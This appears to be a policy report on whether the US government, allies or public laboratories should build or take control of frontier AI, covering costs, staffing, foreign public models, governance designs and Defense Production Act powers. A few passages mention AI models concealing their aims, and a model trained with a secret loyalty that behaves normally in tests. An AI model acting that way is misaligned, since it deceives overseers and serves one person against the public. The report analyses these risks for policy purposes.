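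DOE has scientific measurements that no company can match, and it is already turning some of its laboratories' work into training tasks for Genesis-Science-1. But a general model also needs many thousands of tasks in programming, law, office work and other fields where DOE has no special advantage. Developers use strong models to write much of this material. Leading American companies generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' output, so a public laboratory would need special permission or have to start with open-weight models.

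A laboratory that worked only for government scientists could avoid most of the high cost of serving users, but it would also give up the revenue. Customers also show a developer where its model fails on real work, and a few thousand physicists would find a narrower range of failures than a hundred million office workers would.

Large companies have struggled to reach the frontier despite having the money. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted only five companies able to spend the billions a cutting-edge model requires, and judged in mid-2026 that three of them were not succeeding despite the spending. It attributed Meta's trouble to dysfunction and changes of leadership. Meta has since released a much better model, Muse Wonder, but in November it scored 44 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.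 Meta has chips, experienced researchers and no need to ask Congress for money, so an agency should not expect to do better just by matching its budget.

### What it would cost

The cost depends on whether the government wants one model or a lasting place at the frontier. The example run uses about 31 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $125 million at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. Including the experiments raises the computing cost to between $0.5 billion and $1.2 billion, before staff and data. Congress could afford this, since DOE's Office of Science received about $8.4 billion in 2026, but the Senate committee's proposed ceiling of $467.8 million for Genesis work would not cover even the low estimate.

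Competing year after year would be harder. OpenAI's $50 billion computing commitment for 2026 is about six times the Office of Science's whole budget, which also pays for particle accelerators and fusion experiments. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

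Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that a serious attempt by a group of countries to reach the frontier would take something like $500 billion over four years and about 3 million Blackwell-class chips. He calls these figures educated guesses. By the same arithmetic as before, 3 million chips would finish 10²⁶ operations in about ten hours, so his project is sized to keep up with companies that will train much larger models, run many experiments at once and serve customers throughout, rather than to train one model of the 2026 kind.

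The Genesis Mission has not yet shown that DOE can raise new money on anything like this scale. As Lockwood understands it, the $293 million offered in March 2026 came out of other DOE offices' research budgets, and those offices then had to compete to get it back. DOE could not fund a frontier programme this way without closing much of its other science.

### Staff and time

Most US civil servants cannot earn a salary above about $197,000 in 2026, though some agencies have special authority to pay scientists more. AI companies have offered a few people packages worth more than $100 million (Pueyo, 2026, *The $100M Worker*), which would take about 500 years to earn at the federal limit. Ordinary researchers at leading companies receive shares, which can become worth far more than their salaries and which no agency can offer.

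The national laboratories have more freedom to set pay because nearly all of their staff work for contractors and are not civil servants. Argonne's contractor, for example, belongs to the University of Chicago. Contractors set salaries under DOE's oversight, outside the federal pay scale. The government limits how much of any one person's pay it will reimburse ($671,000 in 2025), but agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need. A laboratory could therefore pay a good researcher several times a civil servant's salary, but it could not offer shares in a fast-growing company.

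Researchers choose jobs for reasons besides pay. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited researchers from AI companies on public-sector pay, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But people who join a testing institute usually want to work on safety, and the same appeal might not work for a laboratory that tried to advance capabilities. Such a laboratory would also need many more researchers.

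The Department of Energy (DOE) has model-building staff spread across several laboratories. Its *ModCon* (2026) describes a consortium led from Argonne, with managers at several other laboratories and 16 early model teams working on subjects such as power grids, particle accelerators and magnets. This arrangement suits scientific models because it keeps experts close to their data and instruments, but a frontier model needs a large team working on one system for months. DOE could create such a team, and its staff know how to run enormous computers, but the consortium is not set up to become a frontier laboratory.

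AI can now do some of the work. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its systems, and an American laboratory could buy the same kind of coding agent. Such agents would help with a shortage of engineers, but they would not replace experiments or good judgement about which ones to run. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that making engineering 1.6 times as fast made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Experiments still need chips, and engineering is only part of the labour. METR's later findings suggest that the effect has grown. AI companies also use their newest models internally before anyone else can buy them.

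Time may be the hardest problem. Lux is small, yet it opened several months late, just over a year after its announcement. Leicht estimates that a big data centre would realistically take 18 to 24 months, and a US agency would first need an appropriation. If METR is right, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before, though METR warns that the result may hold only for well-defined tasks that are easy to score. Even so, a laboratory that started planning now would have to aim at the frontier of 2028 or 2029, and its first model would probably be practice in training models.

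Given these constraints, DOE would quite likely be able to build a competent general-purpose model if Congress paid for it and Solstice opened. It would be unlikely to build one that led the field, even with several billion dollars a year. Its chances would improve a lot if a leading company shared its methods and staff, but that would be joint development, not the work of an independent public laboratory.

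### What public bodies abroad have trained

Several governments have already paid for large models. The compute figures below are estimates from the six-operations rule of thumb.

| Model | Builder and date | Weights | Training compute | Compared with the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi, 2023 | 180 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | About 70% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 86% for GPT-4 |
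| Apertus | Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre, 2025 | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | On general knowledge, similar to a Meta model from 2024 |
| K-EXAONE | LG, with South Korean government support, 2026 | 236 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 32 on Artificial Analysis's index, when the leaders scored about 50 |
| K2-Horizon (largest) | Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, Abu Dhabi, 2026 | 375 billion | 2 × 10²⁴ | Somewhat behind the leading companies |

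Apertus is the closest example of what a US national laboratory might build alone. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained the model on a public supercomputer, using about 4,000 Nvidia chips, and released it in September 2025. The model covers more than 1,000 languages, and they published its weights, data and methods. It was well behind the best company models in mathematics and programming, though its makers had not tried to match those models. It succeeded as an open research model for people who need to know what went into it.

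The Emirates have gone further towards a permanent public effort. Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute released in September 2023, was then among the strongest open models. Open models from China soon overtook it. K2-Horizon shows that another state-founded institute in Abu Dhabi could still train a large, modern model in 2026, but using about a fiftieth of the compute in the Solstice example.

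In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry picked five company teams, promised them chips and data, and asked them to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry planned to drop teams at regular reviews, and it eliminated two in January 2026. One was Naver, a large internet company, which was dropped partly because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry added a new team in February. This arrangement gives companies a reason to compete and lets the government stop paying for work that falls behind. The K-EXAONE score suggests that the 95 percent target was still far off at the start of 2026.

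China's state laboratories have built large models for years without leading the field. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced WuDao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The model used only a fraction of its weights at a time, so the comparison exaggerated its power. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1 by training Alibaba's Qwen3 further on a lot of scientific material. The laboratory reported that Intern-S1 beat the best closed models at some specialised tasks in chemistry and materials. In February 2026 it released a version with about a trillion weights.

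China also has the top-ranked computer on the Top500, LineShine, at a national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen. There is no public sign that anyone has used it to train a frontier model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot remain China's leading AI developers, so its experience gives little support to the idea that a state with enough supercomputers will overtake its own companies.

The European Union is mostly planning to supply computing power. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and in January 2026 the Council extended EuroHPC's legal powers to cover them. A gigafactory would be about as large as Solstice. The EU has much less money for building models. OpenEuroLLM, a project by universities, companies and supercomputing centres to build open models in European languages, began in 2025 with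 a budget of €37.4 million, which would pay for about a third of the example run.

These efforts do not show what a public body could do with a frontier budget, because no model in the table used more than 7 percent of 10²⁶ operations. They do show that public institutions can train large models competently, and that such models quickly fall behind when their successors have to wait for another grant.

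### The dependence argument for building anyway

Countries without a frontier developer have a reason the United States lacks to build frontier AI. Leicht explains it in *The Moonshot* (2026), written days after a June 2026 US order cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5. If the best AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and the United States may withdraw access to it without warning, then a country needs its own to be secure. Leicht accepts this logic but doubts the premises. Models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough, or allies may be able to negotiate reliable access.

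A country that built its own model would still depend on others. Chatham House concludes that even the United States and China cannot be fully self-sufficient in AI. A European laboratory would still need American chips, and its engineers would probably want American coding agents. Washington could withhold both, and could also retaliate by restricting trade or withholding military intelligence.

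Leicht's plan tries to deal with this. A coalition would probably start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join later. Members would hand over their money on the first day and could not take it back, making it harder for the United States to persuade them to leave. The coalition would fund a company-like organisation, let it hire engineers from existing laboratories at market pay, and interfere as little as possible. It would secure chips by using its members' position in the supply chain, which rests above all on the Dutch company ASML, the maker of machines that advanced chip factories need.

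He does not recommend starting the project yet, and does not expect it to happen. He thinks a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, as chips become scarcer and the leading companies pull ahead. For now he prefers that a country host a large data centre for an American developer in exchange for the same access to its models that American customers get. He would change his mind if Washington blocked such deals and governments became willing to pay for the project.

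*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that mid-sized economies could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling the computing power they have or plan to build. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in such countries, although a much-cited researcher may know little about how companies train their current models. Kaplan's figure makes the claim about computing power more plausible than it was in 2025. But the *Blueprint* and Leicht disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the *Blueprint* accepts that keeping up would probably take much more investment, and Leicht's $500 billion is mainly an estimate of the cost of keeping up.

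In a reply to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes that the same coalition first use its combined position in the supply chain to bargain for access, and keep the expensive project as a fallback. This would cost far less and would test whether the members can stay together. The record so far is discouraging, since ASML's monopoly has brought the Netherlands more American pressure and very little influence. The proposal assumes that several such assets would give their holders more bargaining power together, but nobody has tried combining them.

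### Following close behind

A public laboratory could instead aim to stay some months behind the best models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach a given level of capability. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now, or a little over two days on Solstice. Chinese companies show that following can work. According to Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, evaluations over the past year have consistently put their models months behind the American ones.

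Leicht thinks following the leading labs is a weaker strategy than it sounds. A follower that does all its own research spends nearly as much as a leader and gets a worse model. A follower that learns from the leaders, for example by training on their models' answers, saves money only while those models remain available. If it releases its weights, everyone, including terrorists, gets each dangerous capability a few months after the leaders do, and the leaders have less time to prepare defences and earn back their costs. If a lead of a few months does decide who is powerful, a follower has not solved the problem.

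These are good objections to following as a way of matching the United States, but they matter less to a government with more modest aims. A hospital system or tax office that loses access to the best American model would much rather have a year-old model on its own computers than none. So would a DOE laboratory that needs a model it can keep unchanged for years. A government could meet those needs by maintaining and adapting open-weight models, with occasional training runs of its own, for a small fraction of the cost of working at the frontier.

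## Choosing between several company projects, one national project and an international one

A government that wants control over frontier AI can regulate the companies, merge them into one national project, or share a project with other countries. It can also leave the companies in private hands but let investors from any country buy shares in them. It does not have to build a new laboratory, which would probably trail the companies.

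Six tests help to compare these options:

- racing: whether the arrangement gives developers or countries a reason to hurry
- security: how hard it makes the weights to steal
- care over safety: whether the people in charge would test a system properly, and delay it if necessary
- concentration of power: how few people would control the best AI, and who could stop them from misusing it
- speed: how soon the arrangement could start, and whether it could keep up
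- legitimacy: whether the people it affects would accept its right to decide

### What merging the companies would change

The most detailed comparison of one project with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought thinks centralising Western development is "probably net bad" but stresses that it is very unsure. Some steps of its argument are much firmer than others.

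Competing companies have a reason to release models before fully testing them. Merging them into one national project would reduce this pressure almost by definition, because the project would have no domestic rival to beat. This fits the mathematical race model, in which fewer teams usually means a lower risk of disaster. The size of the benefit is a guess, however, because regulation could slow several companies down at once, and teams inside a single project might still compete with each other. Competition also does some good, since companies examine their rivals' systems and publish safety research to look responsible. They may build safer products too, if customers want them and can recognise them. Recognising them is hard, because customers have no way to notice that a model is concealing its aims, even if they notice more obvious faults such as rude answers.

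The effect on the race with China is much less certain. Pooling American chips could speed up the project, and a bigger lead would give it time to pause when the systems became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own companies, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A merged project would probably also be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. And if its leaders had won their budget by promising to beat China, stopping would be politically hard for them.

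Forethought guesses that China would speed up enough to make the race more intense. This is one of the weakest steps in its case, because China is short of advanced chips and may not be able to speed up much, a possibility Forethought acknowledges. The opposite guess also has problems, because many of the companies' chips serve paying customers, and a merged project could not use them all for research without cutting those customers off.

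A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to the government's security experts. It would also be a more attractive target, and spies might start trying to infiltrate it earlier. If it grew larger than the companies it replaced, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought concludes that centralising would probably help more against criminals and weaker states than against China, which has the resources for a difficult theft and would have a stronger motive to attempt one.

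The level of protection required is very high. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached level 3, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a determined state takes level 4 or 5. Many government sites with this kind of protection require staff to be citizens, disclose their finances, ask permission to travel to conferences, and work in windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield expects no company would accept such conditions unless the government imposed them on its competitors too.

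A government could impose these conditions on five companies without merging them. That would cost more than protecting one project, and Forethought says it lacks the expertise to judge whether the protection would be good enough.

Forethought's deciding argument is concentration of power. A merged project would control more computing power than any one company does now, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice wrongdoing. No competitor would force it to sell its best systems, so its leaders could keep those while everyone else used weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the president, who could give one project more attention than each of five.

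The direction of this effect is hard to dispute, though its size depends on the project's design. Congress could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, ban the project from lobbying, and require it to publish its risk assessments. But the project's leaders could later persuade the government to drop these rules, whereas a company that stops selling good models loses its customers to a rival.

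Forethought's conclusion also depends on how likely one thinks people are to lose control of AI. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent might accept a dangerous concentration of power in exchange for time to work on safety. They would still have to show that a merger would provide that time, which again depends on the guess about China.

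Some supporters of a merger think one will happen anyway, so governments should start planning a good one. They expect training to become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought replies that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market has room for two developers. Anthropic's modest training runs in 2026 also make it less likely that cost alone will leave only one developer.

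### Whether a government or a company is more likely to abuse the power

Anyone who seizes power now needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and they can refuse. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) warns that AGI could automate much of this work, along with propaganda and intelligence analysis. The director of a national project, or the president they report to, might then need very few willing helpers. One method would be to train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served one person when it mattered. Forethought thinks this would be easier to hide in a single project because fewer independent experts could examine its models.

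An elected leader could also entrench power without a coup, such as by using the project's systems to watch opponents while denying them equally good tools. Supporters of a national project trust courts, Congress and elections to prevent this. Their favourite precedent, the Manhattan Project, gives reason to doubt this, because only a handful of congressional leaders knew that it existed and Harry Truman did not learn about it until he became president.

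The usual reply is that companies pose the same danger and nobody elected their chief executives. Spencer Ackerman argues this forcefully in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objecting to leaving it to "oligarchs". *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) describes how a company might gain such power. A government without its own experts has to rely on the companies that supply its AI. Those companies could use that reliance to escape oversight, shape policy and, in an extreme case, subvert democracy.

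Financial power is already quite concentrated. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who said the ten largest companies, most of them now AI companies, make up 38 percent of the value of the S&P 500 share index. Another imagined the three largest AI companies selling personal data to a government that used it for surveillance, in which case the companies and the government would each make the other more dangerous.

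The reply refutes the idea that private ownership is safe in itself, but it is a weaker argument for a merger. A chief executive who tried to seize power today would face rival companies with similar models, as well as a government with courts and an army. A merger would remove the rivals and put the army on the same side as the AI. The reply would be much stronger if one company pulled so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered. Forethought suggests ways to prevent that, such as requiring the leader to sell cheap access to its nearly-best models, or to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. The second remedy would put powerful weights in more places from which they could be stolen.

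Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that he did not know, and that it seemed unlikely on the current trajectory. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he was also "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government.

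Altman was renegotiating OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon at the time, so he had a reason to sound deferential. But he also called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent", which was unlikely to please the Pentagon. His argument about legitimacy is reasonable, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board. However, it does not address the worry about what a government would do with the technology.

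Adam Thierer argues against government control of AI in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by the R Street Institute, which favours free markets. He argues that nobody knows in advance which technical ideas will work, so many firms should compete to find out. If the government owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which uses to develop, and he expects this would lead to stagnation. He also fears for free speech, because these systems handle so much information. He would rather address AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

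Thierer's argument about discovery is a good argument against a single project. South Korea's programme, which set five company teams against each other, shows that even a government that pays for models can see the value of competition. His argument is less convincing when he applies it to "soft" nationalisation, by which he means public shares in AI companies or agreements to share their profits. Senator Sanders wants the public to own a half share in the large AI companies, which could give officials real control. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes non-voting stakes whose returns would go into a public fund. Such stakes would not let officials choose a company's research, though the government might still regulate the company less strictly to protect its dividends.

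This dispute does not follow party lines. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Ma (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation while Trump was considering government equity stakes.

### A partnership with allies

Belfield proposes a joint project of the US government, allied democracies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. He models the project on the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and several allies. Countries that put in more money get more of the technology and get it sooner.

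The partners would begin with a pilot, a single frontier training run with thorough risk assessments. They would order the next generation of AI chips for it in advance, because companies would already have bought the current one. If the pilot went well, they would pay for a larger run. Later they would bring in the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, or exclusively. Eventually the partnership might share evidence about its training runs with rivals such as China, to show that it was not preparing a surprise attack.

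Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven tests similar to the six used here. He ranks the allied project first on five of them, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he does not expect them to settle the debate.

Belfield's allied project does well on misuse and peace because allies would ask questions and could refuse to take part in anything reckless. The weak point in his case is that allies would have little power over decisions. He expects the United States to make the final ones, with allies merely notified or consulted, and he suggests putting the computers in the United States under American security. An ally that objected could stop paying, which would matter a great deal while the project still needed money and chip-making equipment, but much less once the finished model was running in the United States.

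He also assumes that developers will keep improving AI mainly by using more computing power, and expects a frontier cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030. He says that big improvements in methods would weaken the case for the partnership, and Anthropic has since made such improvements. Sharing costs is still attractive, given what the companies spend each year, but it is now less clear that only a group of governments could afford the work.

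Forethought's work-in-progress note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a design meant to give allies more than a promise of consultation. Its model is Intelsat, an organisation of governments founded in the 1960s that built a worldwide satellite network and gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment.

The AGI version would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and the other founders 15 percent between them. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide those alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United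 States could therefore block any major decision but would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

Physical controls would support the voting rules. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them all down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock a model. If these controls worked, they would be a much better check than the right to complain. Nobody has tried them at this scale, though. A model must also be unlocked to run, so the encryption would protect stored copies better than copies in use.

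Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would do the work under contract. Other countries could get cheap access and a share of the profits if they stopped their own frontier training. Those that refused would lose all trade in AI. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it was far enough ahead to stop when necessary. The author accepts that AGI would arrive sooner, but thinks better control would be worth it. This is a serious gamble, because if China kept training its own models, the project would have sped up the most dangerous part of AI development without gaining the time it was meant to provide.

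The 2026 note tentatively ranks an international project above the realistic alternatives, while Forethought's 2024 note leaned against centralising. The two are compatible, because the 2026 note relies on other countries to restrain the United States, and a purely national project would lack that restraint. The 2026 note's main doubts about an international project concern bureaucracy, the novelty of the arrangement, and a greater concentration of power than under well-regulated companies.

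The hardest part may be persuading Washington to join. Allies could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chip-making machines, though the Dutch monopoly on those machines has given the Netherlands little influence so far. The author expects countries to make much bolder threats if they come to believe that superintelligence is close. This prediction is plausible but impossible to check beforehand.

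### A CERN-like laboratory

European countries founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, because particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and small countries to build alone. Academic researchers face the same problem with frontier AI. An AI laboratory modeled on CERN would employ scientists from many countries, working on equipment that the members jointly owned.

In its mildest form, an international project would be one more AI developer. Bostrom doubts that it could keep up with companies, since governments would first have to negotiate its treaty, funding and staffing. It also wouldn't stop anyone else from building AGI. Security would be a bigger problem than at CERN, where nobody gains a weapon by stealing the results. An AI laboratory would have to keep its model weights secret while employing people from rival countries, some of whom might have diplomatic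 protection.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an international consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The consortium would concentrate on safety and distribute the benefits.

MAGIC would greatly reduce racing if every capable country joined and obeyed, but most of that reduction would come from the moratorium. Countries that could verify and enforce such a ban would already have ended the race, and could then take their time deciding whether they wanted a joint laboratory at all. If they could not enforce it, MAGIC would be a slow, careful developer competing with fast ones. A world monopoly would also concentrate power to an extreme degree, even with many governments in charge of it.

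A project under the United Nations could claim more legitimacy than one run by a club of rich democracies and would be more likely to include China. Forethought thinks a UN project is less feasible, partly because disagreements in the Security Council could paralyse it.

### Open global investment

Bostrom observes that a US national project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people from ownership and influence. He proposes instead that one or more companies build AGI and that investors everywhere, including foreign governments, be free to buy shares. The host government would set safety rules and could block a dangerous product, but it would promise not to seize the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares. The companies could make seizure harder by keeping some data centres abroad, possibly with remote switches that a group of countries could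 use together.

The idea is to give powerful people a reason to protect the arrangement. A Chinese investment fund that owned part of the leading developer would gain from its success, so China might be a little less desperate to overtake or sabotage it. Bostrom does not expect this to make China abandon its own projects. The United States would have to become much more open to foreign investment. He imagines a single foreign country owning as much as 20 percent of the developer, but current US rules allow the government to block even minority stakes on security grounds.

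He compares fairness using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. On this measure his model is somewhat fairer, though still extremely unequal.

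The comparison is about who would own the shares, but control could be distributed quite differently. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and a special class, which might go to founders, carries 1,000. If the founders owned one share in every thousand, and theirs were the only special shares, they would have slightly more than half of the votes. Bostrom says that the numbers are only examples and that votes should ideally be spread widely too. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objects that the plan would legitimise the huge stakes of founders and early investors. Another suggests diluting those stakes heavily, which the current owners would surely resist.

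Bostrom's strongest argument is that his model is practical. It uses existing company law and property rights, needs no large public budget, and could start at once because the present situation already resembles it. It also leaves power divided between companies and the state. But the model is mainly a plan for ownership, and it works with one developer or several, so it does not settle whether developers should compete. Spreading data centres abroad to prevent seizure would also give thieves more places to attack.

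### Companies under regulation

A government could also leave several companies in competition and supervise them much more closely. In the system Belfield describes, companies would tell the government about a frontier training run beforehand and submit a risk assessment. Later, they could be required to ask for permission. They would also have to meet security standards. Owners of large data centres would report how their chips were being used, so that nobody could train a frontier model in secret. Independent testers would examine each model before release.

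A regulator with these powers could order every domestic developer to pause at the same time. Companies could then be careful without falling behind each other, which is much of what a merger is meant to achieve. Neither the regulator nor a national project could pause developers in China.

This option could fail if the regulator does not understand the technology or cannot act quickly. In 2025 Vaintrob found that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to concern AI, and blamed slow government adoption on scarce talent, complicated purchasing and old computer systems. Bostrom adds that written rules may be too slow when very rapid progress requires decisions every week, and suggests placing government representatives inside the companies. These weaknesses would harm a national project at least as much, because a government that cannot find enough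 experts to supervise five companies would struggle to run the work itself. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless centralised project could do more damage to national security than leaving things as they are.

Regulated competition is also easier to reverse. A government can merge companies later if regulation fails or if spies keep stealing weights, but splitting up a national project would be much harder once its leaders controlled the most powerful AI in the world and had reasons to keep it. Unless a government has good evidence that several companies cannot be made secure, regulating them is the better choice for now, and the government could also encourage wider share ownership. However, Forethought expects a bigger difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement than between one project and several.

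The table gives a judgement of each option, assuming that a reasonably competent government sets it up.

| Option | Racing | Security | Care over safety | Concentration of power | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies under regulation | Continues at home unless the regulator can pause everyone | Fair; good only if the state imposes and supports high standards | Depends on the regulator's skill and independence | Lowest, while no company is far ahead | Fast; the companies already exist | Moderate; elected governments set limits, but private owners decide a lot |
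| One national project | Little at home; may worsen with China | Probably best against criminals; unclear against China | More time at home, but pressure to beat rivals | Highest | Slow to set up; could be fast once it had the companies' staff and chips | Moderate at home, low abroad |
| Allied partnership, US decides | Little among members; China may still race | Good, with more people to vet | Better if allies can see the evidence | High; allies can advise or leave | Slow | Better than a national project |
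| Intelsat-style project with shared controls | Little among members; worse if China refuses to stop | Good if the shared controls work; untested | Good if the project gains a real lead | High, but other countries can restrain the US | Slow; needs a treaty | Fairly high among members, lower elsewhere |
| CERN-like laboratory | Adds a competitor, unless a worldwide ban removes the others | Weakest, because of its international staff | Probably high | Low as one developer among many; very high as a monopoly | Slowest | High if membership is broad |
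| Open global investment | Slightly less between countries; companies may still compete | Fair; data centres abroad add risk | Depends on regulation and shareholders | Moderate; depends on who holds the votes | Fast; close to present arrangements | Broader than national ownership, but favours the rich |

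## Taking over company research: powers and legal limits

A national project would need the companies' models, computers and researchers. Some companies would probably provide much of this in return for a generous contract. If one refused, the US government could use several legal powers, but Congress wrote most of them with steel, ammunition or nuclear secrets in mind. They work fairly well for buying a product ahead of other customers or stopping a sale, but badly for obtaining a trade secret, and no ordinary power can make a researcher work for the state.

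### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, the act originally had seven titles, and Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including Title II, which allowed the government to requisition property. Titles I, III and VII remain in effect.

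Title I is the part of the Defense Production Act that can force a company to act. It is the basis for priority orders, including those with the DX rating that the US-China Commission wanted for AI goods. It also lets the president require a company to accept an order that it is able to fill, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets them and on what conditions. Agencies routinely use priority orders, including for software. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how far courts would let it reach.

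A priority order for ordinary access to a model would be easy to defend. DOE's scientists would get access before other customers, and DOE would pay for what they used. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed the order would risk a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

A developer could much more easily resist an order for its weights. Leading developers mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights, and Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply. The department can override that default, and some agencies have claimed that the act covers even products a company has never made. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly. The government would have a better case if the developer already installed its model on other customers' secure servers, because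 the government could order the same service. But it would then get a working copy on the usual terms, which might not let it retrain the model or even inspect the weights.

Removing safeguards is harder to classify. If officials only want the company to drop contract terms that forbid certain uses, they can argue they are buying an existing product on new terms. The company can reply that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

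Forcing the company to retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests looks more like ordering a new product. Officials could point to the Defense Production Act's definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology item. But they would have to overcome the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before an agency claims vast powers. The company could also argue that the First Amendment protects its training choices as a form of expression, a question courts have not settled. In the nearest precedent, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help the FBI with a locked iPhone. The FBI was relying on a much vaguer law, so the government would have a stronger position under the Defense Production Act.

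A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest and, within days, ask a court to suspend it. It might also give in before any order arrived. Defense Secretary Hegseth presumably hoped for this when he threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, during a dispute over military uses of its models.

The government could also take control of computing power instead of the models. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that a president could direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could do a frontier training run. This would have much the same effect as nationalising the companies, but the government would not own them. She notes that the law's literal text seems to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested. The president would first have to find that the chips were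 scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Chips are scarce enough to make that finding plausible, but a court might still doubt that Congress meant a law about supplies to let a president shut down an industry's research.

### The act's other titles, and when it expires

Under Title III, the government can lend to companies, guarantee their loans, subsidise production or promise to buy what they make. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announces up to $150 million in Title III funding for oil refineries. DOE could similarly help pay for a better-protected data centre and ask to use the developer's models in return.

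Title III funding is small by the standards of frontier AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the fund behind it may carry over no more than $750 million from one year to the next, and purchases or subsidies above $50 million normally need an act of Congress. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, but more than half of that was for chemicals, critical materials and munitions.

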